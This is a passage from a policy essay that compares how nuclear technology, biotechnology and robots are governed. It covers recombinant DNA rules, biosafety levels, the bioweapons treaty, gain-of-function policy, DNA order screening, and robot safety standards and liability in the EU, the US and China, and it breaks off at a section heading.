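Counting material does not work for microbes because they multiply. With unlimited food, a single bacterium that divides every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day, weighing roughly 280 grams in total. An inventory accurate to the gram would not reveal the theft of one drop. Biotechnology governance therefore depends far more on the people who handle the organisms.

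Some of the scientists who worked on gene-splicing wrote its first rules. In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974, he and other leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to pause certain gene-splicing experiments.

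About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need better-protected laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and researchers would put off the most dangerous experiments. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier but meant that the conference did not address misuse.

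The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. A researcher who wants to do an experiment covered by the guidelines describes it to a local biosafety committee. The committee has at least five members, two of whom have no other connection to the institution, and it assesses the organism, the laboratory and the staff's training. Many low-risk experiments are exempt, while a few of the riskiest also need approval from NIH. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding.

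Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had since done countless experiments of this kind without a reported incident. This is a success, although part of the reason may be that the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared. NIH relaxed the rules as evidence of the lower risk accumulated.

Reporting is the weak point in how biotechnology is governed. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial in Pennsylvania. NIH then asked researchers who had used the same type of virus in patients to send their records, and learned of 691 serious adverse events. The guidelines required researchers to report such events promptly, but they had promptly reported only 39.

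The 1975 Asilomar conference worked because few laboratories could splice genes at the time, their leaders knew one another, and most of them depended on the same public funders. The NIH guidelines that followed still apply only to institutions that take NIH money.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy to replace the guidelines. The policy would extend the rules from genetic engineering to all laboratory research on biohazards, including natural germs that cause human disease, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. According to a comparison that NIH (2026) published with the draft, institutions would have to report every incident at the two highest containment levels and any confirmed or potential laboratory infection. They would also have to post their biosafety committee's current members online. NIH took comments until 19 October 2026.

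### Four levels of containment

Laboratories in many countries sort their precautions into four biosafety levels.

| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Work on an open bench, hand-washing |
| 2 | Salmonella | Restricted access, enclosed cabinets for work that could cause splashes or sprays |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Air that flows inwards, two sets of doors, all open work in cabinets |
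| 4 | Ebola virus | An isolated zone, full-body suits with their own air supply or sealed cabinets |

The right biosafety level depends on both the organism and the planned work, because growing large amounts of a germ or spraying it into the air raises the risk. In the United States, the manual that describes the levels is advisory, but it gains force through funding conditions and, for a list of especially dangerous germs and toxins, through the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers and inspects laboratories.

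These levels protect people only while the germ stays in a laboratory built to contain it. In 2004, researchers at a virology institute in Beijing took SARS virus out of high containment after a treatment that they wrongly believed had killed it. Nine people caught SARS, and the mother of an infected researcher died. Health workers stopped the outbreak by tracing and isolating contacts, an ordinary public health measure that did not depend on the laboratory's design.

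### A treaty without inspectors

Laboratory rules of this kind cannot stop a government that wants a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. Members may still keep dangerous germs for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines, so whether a laboratory breaks the treaty can depend on the intentions of those who run it.

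The convention has no inspectors. A small office in Geneva supports the members, who are supposed to exchange yearly reports about their laboratories, and a member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would miss violations and expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. The concern about missed violations is hard to dismiss, because the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can sterilise it before inspectors arrive.

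The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat for years, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

The convention's main success has been to make biological weapons disreputable. The United States, Britain and several other countries once developed them as an ordinary part of defence planning, but no government today admits to having any. This is limited evidence of success, because a ban may also push programmes into secrecy. The US State Department believes that Russia and North Korea still have biological weapons programmes.

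Joy called the American decision to give up biological weapons a "shining example", and he wanted a verification system for robotics similar to the one for these weapons. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no verification system when he wrote, and it still has none. It depends on the good faith of its members, so it is a weak model for stopping a government determined to cheat.

### Research that could make a germ more dangerous

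Some scientists alter germs to learn how they might cause a pandemic. In 2011, two NIH-funded teams reported that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Officials and journals argued over whether to publish the details, but only after the experiments were finished. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year. The episode is an example both of scientists policing themselves and of oversight that came too late.

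The current American rules date from 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. It lists seven outcomes, including making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct germ. Research counts as dangerous if it could cause serious harm to society and if it is intended to produce one of these outcomes, produces one, or has a substantial risk of producing one.

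The review works in stages:

1. Before applying for money, the lead researcher states in writing whether the project could produce any of the seven outcomes.
2. If it could, a committee at the institution helps to weigh the risks and benefits and to write a plan for keeping the project within the rules.
3. An independent national body reviews the plan and advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.
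4. If funded research unexpectedly seems to become dangerous, the researcher has to stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers claimed that their projects posed no such risk. Audits are important because the researcher who makes the first judgement also wants the grant.

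The policy replaced one from 2024 and moved from a list of named germs to a test of what the research might do. The test can cover new organisms that a list would miss, but it is harder to apply, and experts may disagree about how likely an outcome is. Critics quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) object that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

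The rules were not fully working when the government issued them. It gave agencies 90 days to set up the national body and 120 days to publish guidance, putting the deadlines in October and November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps already flagged research on hold until both the body and the guidance are in place.

The government again enforces the policy mainly through public funding. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new law.

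### Screening DNA orders

Researchers no longer need a sample of a germ to obtain its genes. They can email a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. Many companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. If they find a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

The industry began screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids largely by itself. Leading companies formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024, it told scientists with federal life-science grants to buy only from suppliers that screen, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. In May 2025, the president ordered agencies to revise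 or replace that framework, which left the future of screening uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

A test in 2023 showed that the voluntary system was easy to evade. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Microsoft researchers later found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. They warned the software's makers privately, and in 2025 they reported that the updated programs caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

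The Microsoft result also shows that comparing sequences can miss a redesigned toxin, which can have an unfamiliar sequence but the same effect. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that from 13 October 2026 the US standard would require companies to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Eleven days before that date, the government had not published its promised guidance on how to do this.

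The federal DNA screening rules cover only some buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, considers the system for federally funded science workable, but *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend it. *Open Letter* (Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, 2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

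Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to support a legal requirement, because it would bind competitors that save money by not checking. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes that the industry supports such a requirement, and that the UK, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. She also suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply.

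Screening works best while most customers have to buy DNA from a limited number of companies. Benchtop machines let customers make DNA in their own laboratories instead, so the 2024 framework also covered purchases of those machines.

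## Which rules already cover robots?

Most rules that cover robots are product-safety, workplace and liability laws that legislators wrote for machines of every kind. Technical standards add engineering detail, but companies can usually choose whether to follow them. No major market licenses robots in general the way the United States licenses nuclear reactors.

### Four safety standards

ISO cannot force anyone to follow its standards, but companies can have legal or commercial reasons to do so. In the EU, authorities presume that a machine meets a legal requirement if its manufacturer followed a standard that the European Commission has listed for that requirement. In the United States, a workplace inspector can cite a standard as evidence that an employer should have known about a hazard. Customers and insurers may also require companies to follow a standard.

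| Standard | Robots it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | New edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal-care robots | 2014 edition; final draft of a replacement in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |

ISO 10218 divides responsibility for safety between two companies. Part 1 covers the robot's manufacturer, which must provide reliable stop functions, for example. Part 2 covers the integrator, the company that installs the robot with its gripper, sensors and fence. The integrator must assess the whole installation, including whatever tool the arm holds. Part 2 also limits how hard a robot may press or strike a person.

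The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers robots that carry people, support their movements or fetch things for them. ISO describes the replacement as a standard for service robots in personal and commercial use, so it would cover many robots in shops and hotels.

Neither of these two standards fully covers a humanoid in a factory. MTA's *ISO NP 25785-1 link to new work item proposal* explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, while ISO 13482 does not address industrial settings. ISO 25785-1 would fill this gap for robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels.

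According to ISO, the new standard applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover robots at a street fair. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator entirely controls.

ISO gives no publication date for ISO 25785-1. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028. European standards bodies also plan to adopt the standard. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026) links it to the EU's Machinery Regulation, but the Commission has not yet listed the standard. Manufacturers of balancing robots will therefore probably have to comply with the regulation for more than a year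 before they have a dedicated standard to follow.

### The European Union

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It binds manufacturers, importers and distributors. Before selling a robot, the manufacturer must assess its risks, design it to meet the regulation's health and safety requirements, prepare technical documents and sign a declaration that the robot complies.

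Manufacturers of most machines can carry out this conformity assessment themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an independent assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Machines with such safety systems built in also need an independent assessment, but only of those systems.

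The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term includes a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, writes that the term covers far more than many technologists might assume.

The independent assessment also depends on whether the model performs a safety function. Detecting people and stopping the robot is a safety function, while choosing dance steps probably isn't. A balance controller is hard to classify because it exists to make the robot walk, but it also keeps the robot from falling on someone.

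The EU's AI Act of 2024 would have added a second set of requirements for some of these machines. Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the overlap between the two laws was confusing. The EU largely removed the overlap in July 2026 with an amending law, the AI Omnibus. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, only a few articles of the AI Act still apply to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

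The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They will cover only "high-risk" AI, which for machinery means AI in products that need an independent assessment. The term "self-evolving" is undefined, and if a humanoid's learned safety system does not count as self-evolving, the manufacturer may avoid both the independent assessment and the later AI requirements.

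Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts software as a product, so a company that supplies only the AI model may also be liable. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

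The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any robot that connects to a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to design products securely and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. In 2025, a flaw let researchers take over Unitree robots. The 24-hour duty would have applied to that flaw only if attackers were exploiting it, but the later duties would require the company to fix it.

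### The United States

American rules depend on who might get hurt and where. OSHA, which protects workers, has no specific standard for robots, so it relies on general rules about guarding machines and cutting their power before maintenance. Employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could cause death or serious harm. These duties bind the employer who uses the robot, not the company that made it.

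The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is responsible for products that people use at home, at school or for recreation. It does not approve robots before sale, but it can order a recall. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a defect that could create a substantial hazard.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for road vehicles, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. Since 2021, the agency has also required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. The government has no similar reporting system for humanoid robots.

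No federal law appears to set safety requirements specifically for humanoids. The import ban of July 2026 does not require American manufacturers to do any testing. Perlo and colleagues judge that policies written for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover the full range of risks from embodied AI.

### China

China has done the most to write rules specifically for humanoid robots. On 28 February 2026, a technical committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a national system of standards for them, which more than 120 organisations helped to develop. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) lists the system's six parts, which range from basic terms and computing to complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics.

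The system consists mainly of planned standards that committees have yet to write. In August 2026, the ministry invited comments on a draft guide that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua. The ministry issued five standards on 16 November, effective immediately. 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026) reports that they cover joints, hands, training sites, training data and a scale of intelligence from L0 to L5. None is a general safety standard, and all five are recommended rather than compulsory, as the letter T in their numbers indicates.

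Registration has moved faster. In May 2026, the same committee launched a platform that gives each humanoid a 29-character identity code. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that over 100 companies had joined and issued codes to more than 28,000 robots of 200 models. That is more humanoids than were made worldwide in 2025, so the platform may already cover a large share of existing ones. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) confirms that the platform follows a robot from development to recycling.

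The code identifies the country, company, model and individual robot. The accompanying standard makes several demands:

- Manufacturers have to control quality throughout production and recall robots when they discover a common defect.
- Companies have to register every humanoid that they sell or deploy in China.
- A repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation, and has to link the robot to its code again and retest it.
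- Recyclers have to erase stored data, and nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped robot.

Xinhua describes this as a "no code, no market access" rule, but it is unclear what penalty a company would face for selling a robot without a code. The ministry's draft guide in August still listed the coding rules among the standards to be developed, and Xinhua noted that large-scale implementation would be the key step. The code also only identifies a robot, so a registered robot may be just as dangerous as an unregistered one.

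### One accident under three sets of rules

Suppose in March 2027 a shopping centre hires a humanoid robot and an operator from a rental company for a show. The rental company bought the robot new in February. A week before the show, the manufacturer sent out an update to the walking software. During a dance, the robot leaves its marked area and knocks over a spectator, who breaks her wrist.

In the EU, the manufacturer had to assess the robot before sale, including the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. An independent body had to check the robot only if it contained a self-evolving safety system. Exhibitors may display a non-compliant machine at a trade fair or demonstration if they post a sign stating that it does not comply and protect the people present. The rental company could not use that exception, because it covers only robots that are not yet on the market.

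In the United States, probably nobody had to test the robot before the show. The manufacturer could have followed UL 3300, a North American safety standard that covers entertainment robots, but doing so is generally voluntary. The rental company had to protect its operator from recognised hazards, and a precaution such as a barrier might have protected the spectator too.

In China, the Product Quality Law requires manufacturers to inspect products before sale and forbids unreasonable dangers. The robot would also need its identity code. But China appears to have no compulsory safety standard specifically for humanoids, so the manufacturer would largely decide what to test.

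**Who must report the injury?** This depends on who was hurt and what caused the accident. In the EU, the manufacturer must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that the robot breaks the rules and puts people at risk. A single injury may not be reason enough, especially if the manufacturer blames the operator. Manufacturers must also report accidents in which a consumer product kills or seriously harms someone, but a show robot that only trained staff operate may not count as one. The duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI in machinery will probably not be in force yet in March 2027.

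American employers must report a worker's death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation or hospitalization within 24. The rental company does not have to report the spectator's broken wrist to OSHA because she is not its employee, but it would have had to file a report if the robot had hospitalized its operator. The manufacturer may have to inform the CPSC, but only if the robot is a consumer product and the accident points to a serious defect.

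In China, manufacturers and sellers have two working days to report a consumer product that has caused or may cause death or serious injury. As in Europe, it is debatable whether this rule covers a hired robot. The organiser of a public event with at least 1,000 expected participants must report a safety accident to the police immediately, but the shopping centre's show may be too small for this rule to apply.

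In all three places, the manufacturer pays if a defect in the robot caused the injury, and the rental company or the shopping centre may pay if it was careless. The places differ mainly in how hard it is for the spectator to prove what happened.

European courts will be able to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, such as the robot's records. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely, the court can presume the robot was defective. The manufacturer remains responsible for a defect that its own update introduces. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the spectator can claim from the importer instead.

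American liability law varies by state. Bystanders can generally sue the manufacturer of a defective product, but in many states, anyone who blames the design must show that a safer one was feasible. If a trained model controls the robot, they may need to hire experts to argue about how the manufacturer should have trained it. Courts have also disagreed about whether software on its own counts as a product, which matters if a separate company supplied the model. A claim against the shopping centre for failing to put up a barrier might be simpler.

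China's Civil Code lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from either the manufacturer or the seller, and leaves them to settle the matter between themselves. It also makes managers of public places and organisers of events liable if they fail to take reasonable safety precautions. The spectator could therefore claim from the shopping centre without knowing why the robot left its marked area, if she could show that the centre had let people stand too close.

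### Where the rules run out

Safety regulators would find the update to the walking software the hardest part of the case. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the duties of a manufacturer and has to assess the machine again. A routine update the manufacturer planned from the start would not meet this definition, even if it noticeably changed how the robot moves.

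A customer's change may not meet the definition either. Suppose the rental company, not the manufacturer, had added a high kick to the dance. The kick creates a new hazard, but a rope keeping the audience farther back may be enough protection. Nobody would have to alter the robot's safety controls or make it more stable, so the new dance would probably not count as a substantial modification. The robot could then perform in front of children without anyone having to repeat the legal assessment.

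The Chinese standard requires a new test after a repairer replaces a key part, but a software update can change a robot's behaviour far more than a new knee joint. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc thiết lập “căn cước số” cho robot hình người* reports that Yu Xiuming of the China Electronics Standardization Institute warned that responsibility is often unclear after an algorithm upgrade or an accident. In the United States, manufacturers can sell most robots without approval, so they don't need approval to update them either.

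Existing rules cover robots in public places and homes less well than robots in factories. The most detailed standards assume a trained workforce and an employer who controls the site. Sárosi found that standards lag behind the technology, and that researchers have studied standardisation less often than physical safety. The replacement for ISO 13482 should help with shops and homes, but it is a general standard for service robots, and the dedicated standard for balancing robots applies only in factories.

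Exclusions in the EU's Machinery Regulation add to the uncertainty. The regulation does not cover equipment made specifically for fairgrounds and amusement parks, where humanoids have become a popular attraction. An ordinary humanoid that performs there would probably still be covered, but one built only for such shows might not be. The regulation also excludes many electrical household appliances because other EU laws cover them. This works well for washing machines, but it is less clear whether a humanoid that does housework counts as a household appliance, and the other laws contain much less on walking, falling or grasping.

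None of the product rules requires the person running a robot show to have any particular training. A careful manufacturer can specify a safe distance in the manual, but the operator may never have read it. General duties of care still apply and give the operator a reason to be cautious, but a new rental company can't learn from them how far back a crowd should stand.

It may also be unclear who is responsible for an accident. The robot's body, AI model, dance routine and operator can come from four different companies. Liu points out that responsibility is hard to assign when a model or cloud provider controls what a robot can do but the harm happens at a distant site. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the Chinese standards committee, told Xinhua that without reliable real-time data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a product defect. The identity code can show which robot knocked over the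 spectator, but not whether the operator, a stored routine or the model was controlling it when it did.

Some victims would go without compensation even if records were better. A model might make a rare mistake that no test available at the time could have revealed. The Product Liability Directive generally lets a manufacturer escape liability if it can prove that the mistake was undetectable in this way, although individual countries may remove that defence. If the operator and the shopping centre also took every reasonable precaution, the spectator may have nobody to claim from. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue people who use AI carelessly, but withdrew it in 2025. It would not have helped her anyway, because it required someone to be at fault.

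Hacking is a partial exception. If an unknown attacker makes a robot hit someone, the victim can't sue the attacker, but in the EU she may be able to sue the manufacturer for leaving the robot insecure. Under the EU's product liability directive, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes her merely because someone else contributed to the injury. She would still have to show that the robot was defective, and an attacker who controlled its computer may have erased the evidence.

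## Which further rules would suit robots?

Most of the gaps in existing law concern product safety. For example, some software updates don't have to be tested, some robot shows have no barrier, and some accidents can't be reconstructed. People who want states to govern robots like reactors or germs are worried about larger dangers. Each nuclear or biological control relies on some feature of the thing it controls, so their comparison has to hold for each of those features.

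| | Nuclear technology | Biotechnology | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Few; germs multiply, though most buyers get made-to-order DNA from a limited number of companies | Precision gearboxes for humanoids, for now; none for small drones |
| Number of makers | A few large plants per country | Thousands of laboratories | More than 100 companies on China's humanoid register alone; hobbyists can build drones |
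| Ease of detection | High, because of radiation and the size of the plants | Low, because a vaccine plant can also make weapons | High for the machine, low for what its software will do |
| Worst plausible harm | Nuclear war | A pandemic | Today, drone attacks; later, perhaps a coup |
| Civilian value | Electricity, medical isotopes | Medicines, vaccines, crops | Factory work, transport, care, possibly most physical labour |
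| Ability to spread unaided | None | High | None for the body, some for malicious software |

The last row needs two answers for robots, one for the machine and one for its software. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who likens malware to viruses and bacteria because it copies itself from host to host, and adds that drones and robots cannot. But robots run software, and a flaw that researchers disclosed in Unitree's robots in 2025 would have let one hacked robot take over others nearby.

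Material accounting suits robots least. Inspectors can guard plutonium by weighing it because almost none is found in everyday life, whereas motors, batteries and chips are in washing machines and toys. Even the gearboxes that limit humanoid production are too common. If inspectors could account for all but 1 percent of the roughly 3 million that factories make each year, the missing 30,000 would still be enough for 5,000 humanoids. An attacker who used small drones would not need these gearboxes.

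Plant-by-plant licensing also wouldn't work for robots because there would be too many to inspect individually. The United States can station inspectors at each of its power plants, but no agency could put one in every home with a humanoid, so it could at most license the robot's design.

Sales of finished robots could be screened much as DNA orders are. A company that sells humanoids could ask anyone ordering two hundred of them to identify themselves and explain why they want them. Screening wouldn't help a shop that sells drone motors, because an attacker's order looks like any hobbyist's.

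The nearest precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify by inspection, because the same drone can run software that waits for a pilot's approval or software that doesn't. It would therefore have to rely largely on shame and the fear of exposure. Crootof doubts that states would accept a ban. She argues that autonomous weapons share few qualities with the weapons that states have successfully banned, and that governments are unlikely to give up something so effective and versatile.

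Graded containment and local review do suit research on machines that reproduce, a small part of robotics. A university could sort these experiments by risk, much as biologists sort germs. Evolution inside a simulator needs no containment. Robots that a fixed assembly arm builds from a stock of parts need a locked stockroom. Robots that could collect parts and assemble copies by themselves would need a closed room and a limit on their number. A project to make robots that manufacture their own parts should need outside approval before it starts.

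A committee reviewing robot evolution would have a harder job than its counterpart in biology, because people design only the process that generates the robots' designs. Eiben and colleagues call this "second order engineering". The committee would have to assess the machines that might emerge in later generations as well as the existing ones, and revise the precautions as the robots changed. Few laboratories do this work, so review would cost very little. As in biology, the weak point is that a condition on public funding doesn't cover private research.

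### The trouble with analogies

Borrowing a whole body of law is riskier than borrowing a tool. Crootof gives the example of whether to treat an autonomous weapon as a weapon or as a soldier. A weapon is lawful if a commander can use it lawfully, and she thinks a commander can use an autonomous one that way. A soldier has to tell combatants from civilians, and in 2018 she judged that the machines could not. The choice of analogy therefore decides whether the machine is legal.

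Crootof finds that both sides of the debate switch between describing armed robots as soldiers and describing them as weapons. Campaigners for a ban call them soldiers when arguing that robots can't obey the laws of war, then weapons when arguing that states can ban them. Opponents of a ban call them weapons that armies can use lawfully, then soldiers who never get tired or vengeful. Crootof admits that she has done this too.

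Animals are in many ways the closest match to robots, since they act independently and unpredictably, need training, and can't be guilty of a crime. The Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks but practised on its own diesel tanks, so in battle the dogs sought out the tanks that smelled familiar. Robots trained in simulators can fail in a similar way when real conditions differ from those in training. Unfortunately, there is hardly any law on animals in combat that could be adapted for robots.

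Analogies also limit what people imagine. Crootof notes that the term "driverless car" suggests a privately owned vehicle without a driver, though the technology might become a leased service or part of a "smart" highway. Similarly, an autonomous weapon might be a network of sensors, vehicles and central computers, no single part of which would count as an autonomous weapon in a legal review.

Civilian regulators can make the same mistake. Ryan Calo, then a law professor at the University of Washington, gives an example in Brookings' *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). Some critics think the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved surgical robots too quickly because it treated them as a version of keyhole surgery. But if a robot glitches, the surgeons have to switch to operating by hand, which keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer.

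Crootof concludes that autonomous weapons need new law to supplement the old. Her argument is weaker for a home humanoid, because product law already fits much of what can go wrong with one. She also accepts analogies that answer one legal question at a time. A self-driving truck can count as a vehicle for setting speed limits, and as a driver or employee for deciding who pays for a collision.

### Aircraft, cars, medical devices and drones

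Judged in this way, several civilian industries are better sources of rules than nuclear power.

Aviation is the model for learning from accidents. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each aircraft design, and a separate board investigates crashes. Because the board writes no rules, it is free to criticise the agency that does. But the approval system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had delegated much of its work on the aircraft to Boeing, and two of them crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Aviation also has trained pilots and controlled airspace, and robots in homes would have no equivalent.

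Under the American system for cars, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and recall them if a defect appears. This is quicker and cheaper, and it suits machines that sell in large numbers, but many dangers come to light only after they have hurt someone. A recall also works differently when the fix is a download. Perlo and colleagues report that Chinese officials have announced rules for software updates to autonomous vehicles, partly because a company could use an update to conceal a defect.

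Medical-device law deals with updates more directly. A manufacturer can submit a plan of future software changes to the FDA, along with the tests each change must pass. Once the agency has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A humanoid maker could do the same for its walking software. An update that stayed within the tested speeds and forces would go out at once, while one that added kicking would need a fresh review.

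Drone law regulates operators, which robot law mostly does not. According to Perlo and colleagues, the EU requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for every flight, and pilots of autonomous and other high-risk drones must pass courses in theory and practical skill. They add that national authorities often accept a pilot's own declaration that a flight poses little danger to people nearby. Even a short compulsory course would be an improvement for robot shows, where operators have had to guess how far back the crowd should stand.

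### Tests before sale

Perlo and colleagues want national authorities to require safety tests and certification before robots go into public use. Each robot would come with a "model card", a document stating how the developer trained the model, how it scored on safety tests and where the robot is meant to operate. Governments could then ban the robot from operating anywhere else, and audit the manufacturers. Riskier robots would face more tests, so a toy would need far fewer than a driverless limousine. A stricter version would allow only robots with quantifiable proof of safety into public use.

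Perlo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect today's consumer-safety laboratories, which check things like materials and locks, to carry out the tests. They suggest either a national laboratory or private testers. Qin and colleagues list what such a laboratory could measure besides success at a task, including whether the robot stays within its permissions, how it recovers from a failure, whether it remains safe after an upgrade, and whether its records are complete. An ordinary benchmark would count opening a medicine cabinet as a success even if the robot had no permission to open it.

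The hardest problem for certification is collecting enough data to show that serious injuries are rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that a home robot causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours, testers would need about 3 million hours of operation without a serious injury. A thousand robots running day and night would take four months. A software update could then change the robots' behaviour, and strictly speaking the testing would have to start again. Certification therefore has to rely mostly on staged tests of difficult situations, such as a child running at the robot, and on safety hardware that updates cannot alter. These can rule out known dangers without establishing that rare ones are absent.

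### One company to answer for the robot

A person hurt by a humanoid may face four companies that each blame the others. Perlo and colleagues suggest adapting the UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, which makes one company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, the "Authorised Self-Driving Entity" that is legally responsible while the car drives itself. German law makes the "keeper" of a highly automated car, roughly its owner, liable for injuries even if the keeper was not at fault.

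Calo explains why fault is a poor basis for these cases. Courts usually ask what somebody intended or could have foreseen, but people value learned systems partly because they find solutions that nobody foresaw. He warns that there may be victims but no perpetrators. Users may run dangerous robots too often if they never have to pay for the harm, and may avoid using helpful ones if they fear unlimited claims.

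Naming one responsible company would cost governments little and would spare victims a technical investigation. But it might be unfair, and Perlo and colleagues object that holding the keeper liable ignores the manufacturer and whoever updated the software. The responsible company could recover its costs from the others afterwards through contracts, an option an injured pedestrian doesn't have. A small company might still go bankrupt after one bad accident, so the rule would need compulsory insurance to be of much use.

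### Rules for whole systems

Goemans and colleagues argue that testing an AI model on its own will miss abilities that appear when someone builds a larger system around it. If the system is much more capable than the model, they think the company that built the system should share responsibility for testing and safeguards. The model's developer would help by explaining what its own tests covered, and could work with hardware manufacturers to learn how customers use the model in robots.

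Goemans and colleagues concede that the builders are so numerous and varied that a regulator would struggle to identify the important ones. This is less of a problem in robotics than in software, since someone has to sell or install a physical machine. Factory-robot standards already require the integrator to assess the whole installation. Goemans and colleagues discuss robots only briefly, and most of the group works at Google DeepMind, which develops models and would benefit if other companies shared the burden. Their reasoning still holds, because a model that is harmless in a weak arm can be dangerous in a strong one.

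Robots that keep learning after they are sold would be harder for rules to cover. Goemans and colleagues warn that a model that learns continually could drift into unsafe behaviour or lose its safety training. A certificate issued in January might then no longer describe the robot accurately by June, even if nobody had sent it an update.

### A commission that gives advice

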